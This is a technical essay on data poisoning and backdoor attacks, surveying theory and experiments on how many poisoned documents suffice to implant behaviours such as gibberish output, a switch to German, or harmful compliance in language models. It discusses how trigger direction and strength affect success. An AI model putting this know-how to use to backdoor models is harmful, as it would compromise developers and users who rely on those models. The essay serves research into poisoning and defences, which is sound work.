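A gibberish document of 650 tokens carries about 11,400 bits, enough to specify more than 30 random strings of 20 tokens each, or all the answers in a table of 1,000 arbitrary question-answer pairs. A behavior of a million bits needs at least 88 such documents. If the documents have to pass for ordinary prose and carry only 3 bits per token, each still holds almost 2,000 bits. A single document would satisfy this bound for most behaviors that anyone has tried to implant, so something else must make real attacks need hundreds of documents.

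The bound matters when the form of the examples limits how much information each one can carry. A yes-or-no label on an input the attacker didn't choose carries at most 1 bit, so conveying 1,000 bits takes at least 1,000 such examples. If each document can state only one pair from the table, which is about 10 bits, the attacker needs 1,000 documents for the full table, or about 900 for a 90% success rate.

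In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue that a single yes-or-no label can give a learner many bits of information about the underlying rule, which would seem to break this bound. In their example, a learner considers m equally likely rules and then sees an example that only one of them fits, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty. With 1,024 rules, the one-bit label provides 10 bits of information about the rule.

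A single yes-or-no label can reveal more than 1 bit about the rule, but it can't do so on average. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes" on the input and the others predict "no". If that one rule is the true one, the label identifies it. In the other 1,023 cases the label is "no" and eliminates only one rule, so the average gain is about 0.011 bits. Donoway and colleagues also write that the mutual information between a label and a rule, the average amount that one reveals about the other, can exceed the label's entropy, but mutual information is never larger than either entropy. The counting bound therefore still holds for an attacker who wants to be able to install any behavior in a large family. An attacker with one particular target may need fewer examples, if very few are enough to single out that rule.

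### The attacker as a teacher

Random examples are a poor model of an attacker who writes the poisoned examples. Machine teaching studies how someone who already knows the right rule should choose examples for a learner. Its basic quantity is the teaching dimension, which *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) defines as the minimum size of a training set that correctly teaches a model. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) treats poisoning as a special case in which the attacker is the teacher and the goal is a trained model that satisfies some condition, such as giving a certain test item the attacker's label.

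A teacher can show where a cutoff on a line falls with two examples, a "no" just below it and a "yes" just above it. Two are enough whether the position takes 10 bits or 1,000 to specify, because the chosen inputs carry that information. A fixed string takes one example. The 1,000 unrelated questions take 1,000 examples, because an example of one question doesn't reveal the answers to the others. Donoway and colleagues compare random exposure to collecting coupons, where the last few missing items take a long time to turn up. With 1,000 equally common items, it takes about 7,500 random draws on average to see every one, because many draws are repeats that a teacher would avoid.

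A rule that takes few bits to specify can also need many examples. Suppose there are 1,023 inputs and 1,024 rules. One rule always answers "no", and each of the others answers "yes" to just one input, different for each rule. Any of these rules takes 10 bits to specify. A teacher can teach a rule that has a "yes" by showing that one input. To teach the rule that always answers "no", the teacher must show all 1,023 inputs, because any missing one could be the exception. But this is necessary only if the learner must get every input right. A learner that picked a rule with one exception instead would be wrong on less than 0.1% of inputs, which is accurate enough for an attacker who needs only 90%.

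In the classical definition, the learner may pick any rule that fits the examples, so the teacher has to exclude every alternative. In practice, training favors some of the rules that fit over others. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the definition to learners that choose a rule by solving an optimization problem, such as logistic regression, and derives lower bounds for them. No comparable result exists for large language models. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* notes that finding the best training set is still an open problem in general, and is especially hard when no formula gives the learned model as a function of its data. Teaching dimension therefore shows how few examples could be enough for an ideal attacker who fully knows the learner. A real attacker who writes web pages chooses examples less well than that ideal attacker, but better than random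 selection would.

### Counting only the bits the model lacks

The bound for a list of rules treats all of them as equally plausible in advance. A pretrained model is far from neutral, since a switch to German is much closer to what it can already do than a switch to an invented language. The derivation can take this into account. Let P(h) be the probability that the learner gives rule h before seeing any poisoned example. Instead of dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally, give each rule a share δP(h). The probabilities P(h) add up to 1, so the total is still δ, and the same steps lead to

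$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A rule h with probability P(h) = 2^(−b) takes b bits to describe in a code suited to this learner. If P comes from the pretrained model, b is a description length conditional on that model. PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution Q over rules or model weights instead of a single rule. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. This divergence measures how far training has moved the learner from its starting point. Donoway and colleagues note that it can itself serve as a description length.

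The bound can depend heavily on what the model already knows. For a model that already knows German, the 7 bits of the switch give a bound of 79 examples with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A learner that had to acquire the language from poisoned examples alone would need a million bits or more, and the bound would be at least 6.9 million examples. The bound for a random 20-token string stays near 2,500 in both cases. Earlier training can also increase the number of bits an attacker has to supply. If developers have trained a model to avoid a certain kind of answer, P is lower for rules that produce it.

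The bound only holds if P doesn't depend on the poisoned examples. Poisoned fine-tuning meets this requirement when the pretrained model was clean. If the poison is in the pretraining data, there is no separate pretrained model, and the natural substitute is the model that the clean data alone would have produced. But this substitute doesn't account for when the poisoned documents appear in training. The model has learned much less early in pretraining than near the end, so the same behavior can have a different conditional description length at different points in the same run.

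### Measuring the bits from a loss curve

Nobody can list the rules available to a language model and look up P(h), so researchers have to estimate the bits indirectly. One approach, variational coding, adds the model's loss on the data to a KL divergence between a distribution over the trained weights and a prior. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that variational coding often gives loose estimates for deep networks, and that prequential coding gives much tighter ones.

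Prequential coding (the word combines "predictive" and "sequential") measures the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the outputs. For each example, Alice sends the output in a code based on the model's current predictions. An output to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on the example in exactly the same way, and they go on to the next. At the end Bob has all the outputs and an identical trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total message length is

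$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where p_{i−1} is the model after i − 1 examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits this total into two parts. One is what the outputs would have cost under the final model. The rest is an estimate of the bits that describe the final model, and on a graph it is the area between the loss curve and the loss of the final model.

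For the random 20-token string, an unpoisoned model's loss is about 350 bits. Suppose the loss halves with each poisoned example, to 175 bits, then 88, and so on. The losses add up to about 700 bits, twice the information in the string, because one training step doesn't store the whole string and later examples partly repeat the same information. After 12 examples, the loss is low enough for the model to produce the string with 90% probability. A string twice as long would take 13 if it followed the same pattern. This hypothetical case shows how the number of examples needed could grow much more slowly than the PAC bound, even when a model needs repetition.

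Random gibberish shows the difference between the two parts of the sum. Its entropy of 17.6 bits per token remains even when a model has learned the behavior perfectly, so all of it belongs to the first part. Only the loss above 17.6 bits, which occurs while the model still predicts sensible text, counts toward the estimated information in the behavior. High output entropy therefore makes the poisoned documents take more bits to encode without adding to that estimate.

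The split began as a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues, who use it to estimate how much structure a data set contains, warn that it isn't rigorous and recommend it as a crude first estimate when a loss curve is already available. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes part of it rigorous by proving that the excess, which online learning theorists call regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That length is relative to the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce on the same inputs, so it isn't the shortest description in Kolmogorov's sense. The string example, which gave 700 bits for a 350-bit string, also suggests an upper bound.

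Donoway and colleagues define a closely related quantity, excess description length (EDL), for the fine-tuning of language models:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source, so EDL counts only learning that carries over to other inputs. If the outputs are random labels, a model can memorize all of them without getting any better at predicting new ones, and its expected EDL is zero.

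For a backdoor, those other inputs must all contain the trigger. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average loss by only πΔ, so a backdoor with a rare trigger would barely affect an average over ordinary inputs. The classical error bounds have the same problem.

The main use of EDL is to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches one it lacks. Donoway and colleagues predict that in elicitation, each further example contributes less than the one before. In teaching, the contribution per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalize until it has seen enough of the separate pieces. They report that experiments in a companion paper support both patterns. These experiments tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning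 tasks.

In one of those experiments, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, and the information thresholds for the target task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. A threshold is the number of bits per trainable parameter beyond which training a small add-on to the model works less well than training all of the model's weights. The thresholds were about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and above 1 for teaching. This is direct evidence that the information a behavior requires depends heavily on earlier training. But the experiment measured the add-on's capacity on ordinary skills. No one has tested how many fewer poisoned examples a backdoor would need after the same reduction.

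EDL is also hard to use for predicting the poison count, because researchers can compute it only from a training run that already contains the poisoned examples. It changes with the learning rate and other settings, so a comparison between two behaviors is fair only if the training procedure is the same. EDL also takes the examples as given, and an attacker who chose better ones might install the same behavior with fewer. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains that prequential coding in general measures how well a learner forecasts a fixed stream of responses, not the least that a teacher could supply.

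### The prediction for different behaviors

The table applies the bounds to three of the example behaviors, again with a 90% success rate and a 5% chance of failure. It leaves out gibberish, which has no single right output for a rule to match. The last column allows documents of 650 tokens and, for the table of pairs, counts only the answers.

| Behavior | Bits the pretrained model lacks | Random examples that are always enough, for an ideal learner | Fewest documents that could work |
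|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | About 7 | 79 | 1 |
| One random string, 20 tokens | About 350 | 2,456 | 1 |
| 1,000 arbitrary pairs, many per document | About 10,000 | No direct bound | 1 |
| 1,000 arbitrary pairs, one per document | About 10,000 | About 69,000 | About 900 |

Under learning theory, then, the number of poisoned examples can grow with the bits in a behavior, and it must grow when each example can contain only a small part of the behavior and the model can't infer the rest from the other examples or from what it already knows. A list of unrelated pairs with one pair per document meets both conditions, so doubling the list should at least roughly double the count. A longer fixed string fits in full into every document, and a switch to German relies on knowledge the model already has. For those behaviors, the theory is consistent with either a flat or a rising count. If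 the count did rise, the cause would have to be the way networks learn from repeated examples, which these bounds don't describe.

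## When can a fixed number of poisoned examples succeed however much clean data there is?

A fixed number of poisoned examples can keep working as the clean data grows only if the attack can succeed even as the poisoned share of the training data approaches zero. Some theorists have studied how much poison the best possible defense could withstand, and others how little is enough against ordinary training. Their answers differ widely because ordinary training isn't designed to resist poisoning.

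### How much poison can the best defense withstand?

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that tasks which take more data to learn are easier to poison. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular test input correctly with some fixed probability, such as 90%. The paper conjectures that no defense working from N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if more than one example in n is poisoned, a batch of n contains more than one poisoned example on average, so the learner may not get the clean evidence it needs.

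The adversary in the conjecture knows how the clean data is distributed and can delete clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. It only has to reduce the prediction for one input to chance, a weaker goal than making the model produce a chosen payload.

One case they prove is pure memorization. Take 1,000 unrelated questions, all equally common, each with one of 1,000 possible answers. A learner can only guess at a question it hasn't seen. After n examples, the probability that a given question has come up is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, which reaches 90% at about n = 2,300. In a training set of N = 1,000,000 examples, each question appears about 1,000 times, and an adversary who deletes all the copies of one question reduces the learner to guessing at it. The lethal dose is therefore about 1,000 examples, or 2.3 times N/n, which is about 435. With 10,000 questions, n rises to about 23,000 and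 the dose falls to about 100, still 2.3 times N/n.

An attacker who can only add examples needs about as many to create a tie, because 1,000 copies with the same wrong answer balance the 1,000 correct ones. This number is qN from the argument about triggered examples, with q equal to 1/1,000.

In another case, a model can already sort its inputs into groups perfectly and only has to learn each group's label. With K groups and K labels, it needs on the order of K clean examples. Swapping the labels of two groups changes 2/K of the data and defeats any learner that depends on those labels.

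The third case supports the conjecture less well than Wang, Levine and Feizi claim. Each class is a round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the test point is closer to one class's center than to another's by a small distance δ. The adversary moves the second cloud closer by δ. The cloud's old and new positions mostly overlap, so the adversary has to change only a share of its points proportional to δ. The proof also shows that a learner needs *at least* on the order of 1/δ clean examples per class. For the conjecture to hold, this many must also be enough, but telling apart two averages that differ by δ normally takes on the order of 1/δ². In one dimension, a learner that compares the medians of the classes can withstand a poisoned share proportional to δ, which for small δ is much more than the conjectured limit. The conjecture therefore seems to underestimate how much poisoning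 a learner can withstand when the test point is almost equally close to two classes.

In all three cases, the tolerable number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to N. A defender can get this growth by having models vote. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi analyze, trains a separate model on each group of examples, much like the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues. Suppose 50,000 images make 250 groups of 200, and 60% of the models vote for the right label while 20% vote for the runner-up, a gap of 100 votes. Adding or deleting one image affects one group and narrows the gap by at most two votes, so the right answer survives almost 50 changes. With 500,000 images, the same group size and the same vote shares, it survives almost 500.

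This defense is stronger when its models can learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi trained the voting models on altered copies of their images, a standard technique called data augmentation. The models reached the same accuracy with about half the data on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and with a quarter to a third of the data on traffic signs. The number of changes the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled on the photographs and more than tripled on the signs. These results concern the guarantee for one kind of defense, so they don't test whether another could do better.

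Any fixed number of poisoned examples eventually fails against a defense like this, but it may still succeed against ordinary training. An attack strong enough to defeat every possible learner also defeats an ordinary one, so the lethal dose is an upper limit on how much poison an ideal attacker needs. An ordinary learner may fail at a much smaller dose. In the voting example, a single poisoned image can corrupt only one vote out of 250, but when one model trains on all the images together, that image can affect everything the model learns.

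The conjecture is also awkward to apply to a trigger that never occurs in clean data. It concerns the most likely label for a given input, and the clean data doesn't define one for such an input. A defender would have to assume that an unfamiliar phrase should leave the response unchanged, but ordinary training doesn't impose that assumption, and the poisoned examples contradict it.

### Turning a poison rate into a count

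In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study yes-or-no classifiers trained on poisoned data without any defense. The attacker poisons each training example with probability ρ by adding a fixed vector, the trigger, to the input and giving it the target label. The model estimates the probability of a "yes", and its risk is its expected loss compared with the best possible estimate.

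If the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the two classes in its direction, the risk on triggered inputs satisfies

$$\text{risk}_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{risk}_{\text{mixed}} + C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{a}$$

Here risk_mixed is the risk on the mixture of clean and triggered inputs that the model trains on, and C and a are constants that depend on the loss. The quantity h measures how much clean data lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length away from the center of its class, in the trigger's direction.

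The factor 1/ρ comes from averaging. If triggered inputs make up 1% of the mixture and the average risk is 0.001, the risk on triggered inputs alone could be as high as 0.1, because all the errors might fall on them. As the poison rate ρ approaches zero, 1/ρ grows without limit, which works against the attacker, but the average risk also falls as the training set grows.

Wang and colleagues leave the case of a vanishing ρ for future work. Their inequality holds at any training-set size, however, so we can substitute ρ = k/N, where N is now the total number of training examples. Suppose for the moment that h is negligible. If the mixed risk falls as d/N, or alternatively as c/√N, the first term becomes

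$$\frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{d}{N} = \frac{d}{k} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt N} = \frac{c\sqrt N}{k}$$

In the first case, N cancels, so k = d/ε poisoned examples are enough to bring the risk on triggered inputs below ε, however much clean data there is. In the second case, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is c√N/ε, which grows tenfold when the training set grows a hundredfold.

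A model with d adjustable parameters typically has a risk of d/N when some setting of them is exactly right. Worst-case guarantees for models that can only approximate the right answer often fall as 1/√N. The decline can be slower still for methods such as nearest neighbors, for which Wang and colleagues mention a typical rate of N^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of input features. The number of poisoned examples then grows as N^(p/(p+2)), which is almost proportional to N with 100 features.

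The table compares the three cases, assuming that 250 poisoned examples are enough at the smallest size.

| Training examples | Risk falls as 1/N | Risk falls as 1/√N | Nearest-neighbor rate, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 1 million | 250 | 2,500 | About 23,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 25,000 | About 2.1 million |

These counts are sufficient for the attacker, but fewer may work. They also assume that the risk keeps falling at the stated rate even though the mixture changes as the poison rate shrinks. Still, in this comparison fast learners make better use of a few examples, whether poisoned or clean, which may be why success can depend on the number of poisoned examples for some learners and on something close to the poison rate for others.

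As with the bound of Manoj and Blum, we can't tell from the count d/ε whether a more complex behavior needs more poison, because d describes the class of models, not the behavior. The payload in this theorem is also just a single label.

The second term of the inequality can't always be ignored. With absolute error as the loss, C and a are both 1, so the term is h/ρ = hN/k. Here hN is roughly the number of clean examples that lie far out in the trigger's direction, and k is the number of poisoned examples. Their ratio is closely related to the poisoned share among triggered examples, although Wang and colleagues derived it differently and for triggers that are vectors instead of phrases.

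If h stays the same while N grows, the term grows in proportion to N, and a fixed number of poisoned examples stops being enough. The attacker can prevent this by using a longer trigger. For clean data with a bell-shaped spread, keeping hN below 1 requires a trigger about 16 standard deviations long at 10,000 examples and about 23 at 100 million. The trigger therefore needs to be only about half again as long for 10,000 times as much data.

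The attacker can also choose a better direction for the trigger. For Gaussian clean data and a fixed poison rate, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given length points where the clean data varies least. Even then, its squared length has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of N. If the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction eventually succeeds. For example, if a pixel is black in every clean image, any change to it separates triggered images from clean ones, so the model can fit the triggered images without fitting the clean ones less well.

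"Succeeds" here means only that, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's risk on clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant multiple of an unpoisoned model's risk on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues point out that the constant could be very large, so the guarantee may be of little use for a training set of any particular size.

The experiments agree with the theory but don't isolate its main claim. In a simulation with 100 training examples, 20% of them poisoned, triggers worked best in the direction of least variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so either property could explain the result. On CIFAR-10, three subtle image attacks made larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than a simple square patch did, but the comparison didn't measure whether those changes reduce the number of poisoned examples needed.

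Wang and colleagues also extend the result for unused directions to models that generate outputs, where the payload can be any distribution over outputs, from one fixed image to a highly varied set. The theorem fixes the poison rate while N grows without limit, so the number of poisoned examples also grows without limit. It would hold even if one behavior needed a thousand times as many examples as another. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an effect of output entropy on the number needed.

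### When is a single poisoned example enough?

Peinemann and colleagues study vanishing poisoning rates in the extreme case of one poisoned example (k = 1). Their condition for linear classifiers is Cr² > 1 + CNτRr, where C is a training setting. It requires the poisoned example, of length r, to outweigh N clean examples that have length at most R and overlap with it by at most τ.

The attacker can succeed knowing only R, N, the training method and its settings, and a limit on the size of the model's outputs, without seeing any of the clean data. Earlier proofs that one poisoned example could be enough assumed the attacker knew the entire training set.

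One poisoned example can outweigh all the others because it keeps changing the classifier during training until the classifier gives it the attacker's label with enough confidence. Its effect on its own output is proportional to r², where r is its length, because r determines both how much it changes the classifier and how strongly the classifier responds to it. The opposing effect of the clean examples grows only in proportion to r, so a long enough poisoned example always outweighs them. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to any input to make the classifier give it the target label.

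In a space with many dimensions, the attacker's random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every clean example, so τ is small, but N multiplies it. For a linear classifier on images with 3,072 numbers each and 50,000 clean examples, a 95% guarantee requires a τ of about 0.09. The poisoned example must then be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean one. If the attacker knows a direction perpendicular to all the clean data, τ is zero and N no longer matters. The poison then also leaves the classifier's predictions on clean inputs unchanged.

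The argument for neural networks covers ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The networks have no bias terms (constants added at each unit), so multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. If x is a clean input and z is the poisoned example, then

$$f(x + \alpha z) = \alpha\, f\!\left(z + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)$$

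When α is large, x/α is negligible, so the sign of the output depends only on the poisoned example. The rest of the proof shows that training makes f(z) positive, assuming very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The required length of z includes terms that depend on N, so it may grow with the clean data here too.

In practice, much shorter poisoned examples were enough. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and ReLU networks on seven data sets, including emails, medical measurements and images, with about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples each. In the classification tasks, a single poisoned example made the model give the target label to every triggered test input and reduced accuracy on clean inputs modestly at most. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger added at test time was about four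 times that length. Each data set had a fixed size, so the experiments don't show how the necessary length changes as the amount of clean data grows.

The theorems rule out a universal minimum above one poisoned example, but they cover only very simple payloads, where the target is a single label or, in regression, a single number. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so the theorems leave open whether a single example could teach a long string or a set of answers. Peinemann and colleagues say they don't study whether filters would catch the poisoned example.

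An attacker who poisons text can't make one example arbitrarily strong. A language model represents each token by a vector from a table that it learns in training, so the attacker can choose which tokens to use but can't make their vectors longer. Many models also rescale these vectors as they pass through the network. Repeating a phrase may strengthen its effect, but a document has a limited length.

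With a cap on the strength of each example, the attacker has to use more of them. The argument for linear classifiers extends easily to k identical copies of a poisoned example. Their combined push is kr² instead of r², so the condition becomes Ckr² > 1 + CNτRr, or

$$k > \frac{1}{Cr^2} + N\tau\,\frac{R}{r}$$

This has the same form as k ≈ k₀ + cqN. The first term is a fixed number of examples, and the second grows in proportion to the clean data that overlaps with the trigger. If the poisoned examples are as long as the longest clean one and the overlap is again 0.09, about 4,400 copies are enough for 50,000 clean examples. This is a worst-case figure because it assumes that every clean example weakens the backdoor as much as possible. With no overlap, the second term disappears, and one fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for any N.

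In this linear model, an attacker with bounded examples can succeed with a fixed number of them if the trigger lies in a direction that the clean data doesn't use. That number depends on how strongly the trainer regularizes the model and how strong each example is. A language model isn't a linear classifier, so the formula can't predict how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to backdoor one.

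Peinemann and colleagues suggest that their attack may work well on text, because so many texts look reasonable that an attacker could pick random directions among them without standing out. That could keep the overlap small and help the attacker avoid filters, but the strength of each example would still be limited.

### Does feature learning explain constant counts?

A neural network can do something that a linear classifier can't: it can learn a new internal feature that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, argue that this ability makes networks much easier to backdoor. They analyze a model small enough to solve exactly. The clean data forms two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction and gives them the other class's label. The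 model is a single "quadratic neuron",

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

Without the squared term, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. The poison shifts the weights w toward the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger moves an input a distance α in that direction, so the output changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

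The squared term can detect the trigger. In the main analysis, the direction u is set to match the trigger, and poisoning makes the size of β proportional to πα². The squared feature is about α² on a triggered input, so the squared term changes the model's output by an amount proportional to πα⁴. The required α therefore grows only as π^(−1/4). If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it.

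With clean accuracy of 93%, the formulas give the following approximate strengths for a 90% attack success rate, in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger:

| Poisoned share of one class | Linear classifier | With the trigger detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 60 |

Setting u to match the trigger is an idealization, because a real network has to learn that direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, with 10% of the training examples poisoned, u reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger for a fairly weak trigger and 64% for a strong one. So training finds a feature that responds to the trigger, though not a perfect detector.

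They tested the formulas on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections, including handwritten 3s and 8s. In the main tests, the models trained on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian clouds with the same averages and covariances as the images, so these tests leave out the images' other structure. The poisoned share ranged from 1% to 36% of one class, and the required trigger strength followed the predicted exponents closely. For the digits at a 1% share and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. In a separate test, a neural network that could change its internal features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned share than the same network with frozen features.

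This is reasonable evidence that feature learning lets an attacker use a weaker trigger. It gives less support to the paper's suggestion that the same mechanism explains why poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents. The formulas give the share of training examples that must be poisoned, and that share is fixed for a trigger of fixed strength, so the number of poisoned examples would grow in proportion to the data even with feature learning. To keep the number fixed while the data grows 10,000-fold, the attacker would have to make the trigger 10 times as strong.

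Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for all their models, and their largest training set was about 22 times the size of the smallest. By the π^(−1/4) rule, the largest set would have needed a trigger about 2.2 times as strong as the smallest set did. Larger models might represent the same phrase more strongly, which would make up the difference, but Seddik and Seddik ran no experiments on language models.

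The required share stays fixed in this model because the clean data always varies in the trigger's direction. As that variation shrinks, the same shift amounts to more standard deviations, and the required share falls toward zero. (According to the paper's text, triggers need a smaller share of poisoned examples in directions where the data varies a lot, but its formula implies the opposite, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result on low-variance directions.) A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore becomes plausible under the same condition as in the linear case, when the clean data barely varies in the trigger's direction. The analysis can't give that number, because it assumes unlimited training data and a payload of one label.

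## What counts have been measured for simple behaviors?

Learning theory allows k₀, the number of poisoned examples a behavior needs when no clean data contradicts it, to be anywhere from one to many thousands. Souly and colleagues measured it for three simple behaviors: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with harmful requests. They planted these behaviors in models at different stages of training. The number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate and on how the poison was distributed over training, but little on the amount of clean data.

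### Gibberish at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much data, which made eight combinations of model size and data, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion training tokens. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

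The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training, and the threshold for success was a rise of 50. If success had depended on the poison rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the rate that 250 documents give in the smallest model's data.

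However, the experiments tested only three poison counts, so the final results show only that each model needed more than 100 poisoned documents and at most 250. The largest model could therefore have needed up to 2.5 times as many as the smallest. The curves within each run narrow this range. Poisoned documents arrive at a steady average pace, so the point where perplexity jumps shows roughly how many the model has seen. In Anthropic's plots of the 250-document runs, the jump comes at about 190 poisoned documents for the smallest model and somewhere between 100 and 150 for the other three. If there is a trend, the smallest model needs the most. In the two largest models, perplexity also jumped after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in the 250-document and 500-document runs, although the 250-document runs had read about twice as much clean text by then.

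The larger models in this comparison also had more data. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, so the count could have stayed flat because extra clean data made the attack harder while extra parameters made it easier. The runs with half and twice the usual data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. If the count grew with the square root of the data, as the worst-case guarantees in the previous section allow, it would double over that range. The 600-million-parameter model's perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three data sizes, which makes a doubling unlikely but doesn't rule out slower growth.

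### A switch to German and harmful compliance

Researchers can measure a gibberish backdoor during pretraining. They can't do this for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text with or without the trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore used a switch from English to German as their other pretraining behavior. They describe gibberish as a collapse of the model's output distribution, and the language switch as a targeted shift of it.

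Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and ran it for 300 steps, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. In each poisoned text, they inserted the trigger at a random place and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. Runs with different poison rates reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned texts, even though the low-rate runs had seen far more clean text by then.

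The fine-tuning experiments tested harmful compliance, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the total grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each result is the median of five runs. One model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

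GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern for both behaviors. In the figures reported for the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples.

These fine-tuning runs test the effect of clean data better than the pretraining runs do, because the model stays the same while the data grows a hundredfold. Square-root growth would have multiplied the count by ten. Even if the smallest data set needed 50 poisoned examples and the largest 90, the count less than doubled. But Souly and colleagues added ordinary questions and instructions without the trigger. For such data, q is close to zero in the formula k ≈ k₀ + cqN, so the formula also predicts a nearly flat count. In the Llama experiment, they kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned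 examples, so the clean data most relevant to the backdoor grew with the number of poisoned examples, not with the size of the training set.

### Do the fitted formulas hold up?

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that give the attack success rate in terms of the poison count k and the number of training examples n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations for one that matches the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the result was

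$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^k}$$

Every additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent shrinks toward zero, the success rate approaches 100%. To find the count needed for a success rate A, we take logarithms twice:

$$\ln\frac{1}{A} = 0.9^k \ln\frac{n}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/A)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The required count, k, depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which grows very slowly. For a success rate A of 80%, ln(1/A) is 0.223. With 1,000 examples, ln(n/2) is 6.21 and k is about 32. With 100,000 examples, ln(n/2) is 10.82 and k is about 37. With a trillion examples, k would be about 45.

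But 32 and 37 are below the range of 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues report for the same experiment. By their account, 50 poisoned examples bring the success rate to just over 80% at most, but the formula gives 97% for the smallest data set and 95% for the largest. Yet they report that the formula's average error is 0.008, or less than one percentage point.

Rounding may explain the conflict. The unrounded value behind the printed 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, which changes the predicted count for 1,000 examples from about 20 to 65. With 0.95, the formula gives 65 for the smallest data set and 76 for the largest, which agrees with the text. The unrounded formula may therefore fit well, but the printed one is too imprecise for calculating a poison count.

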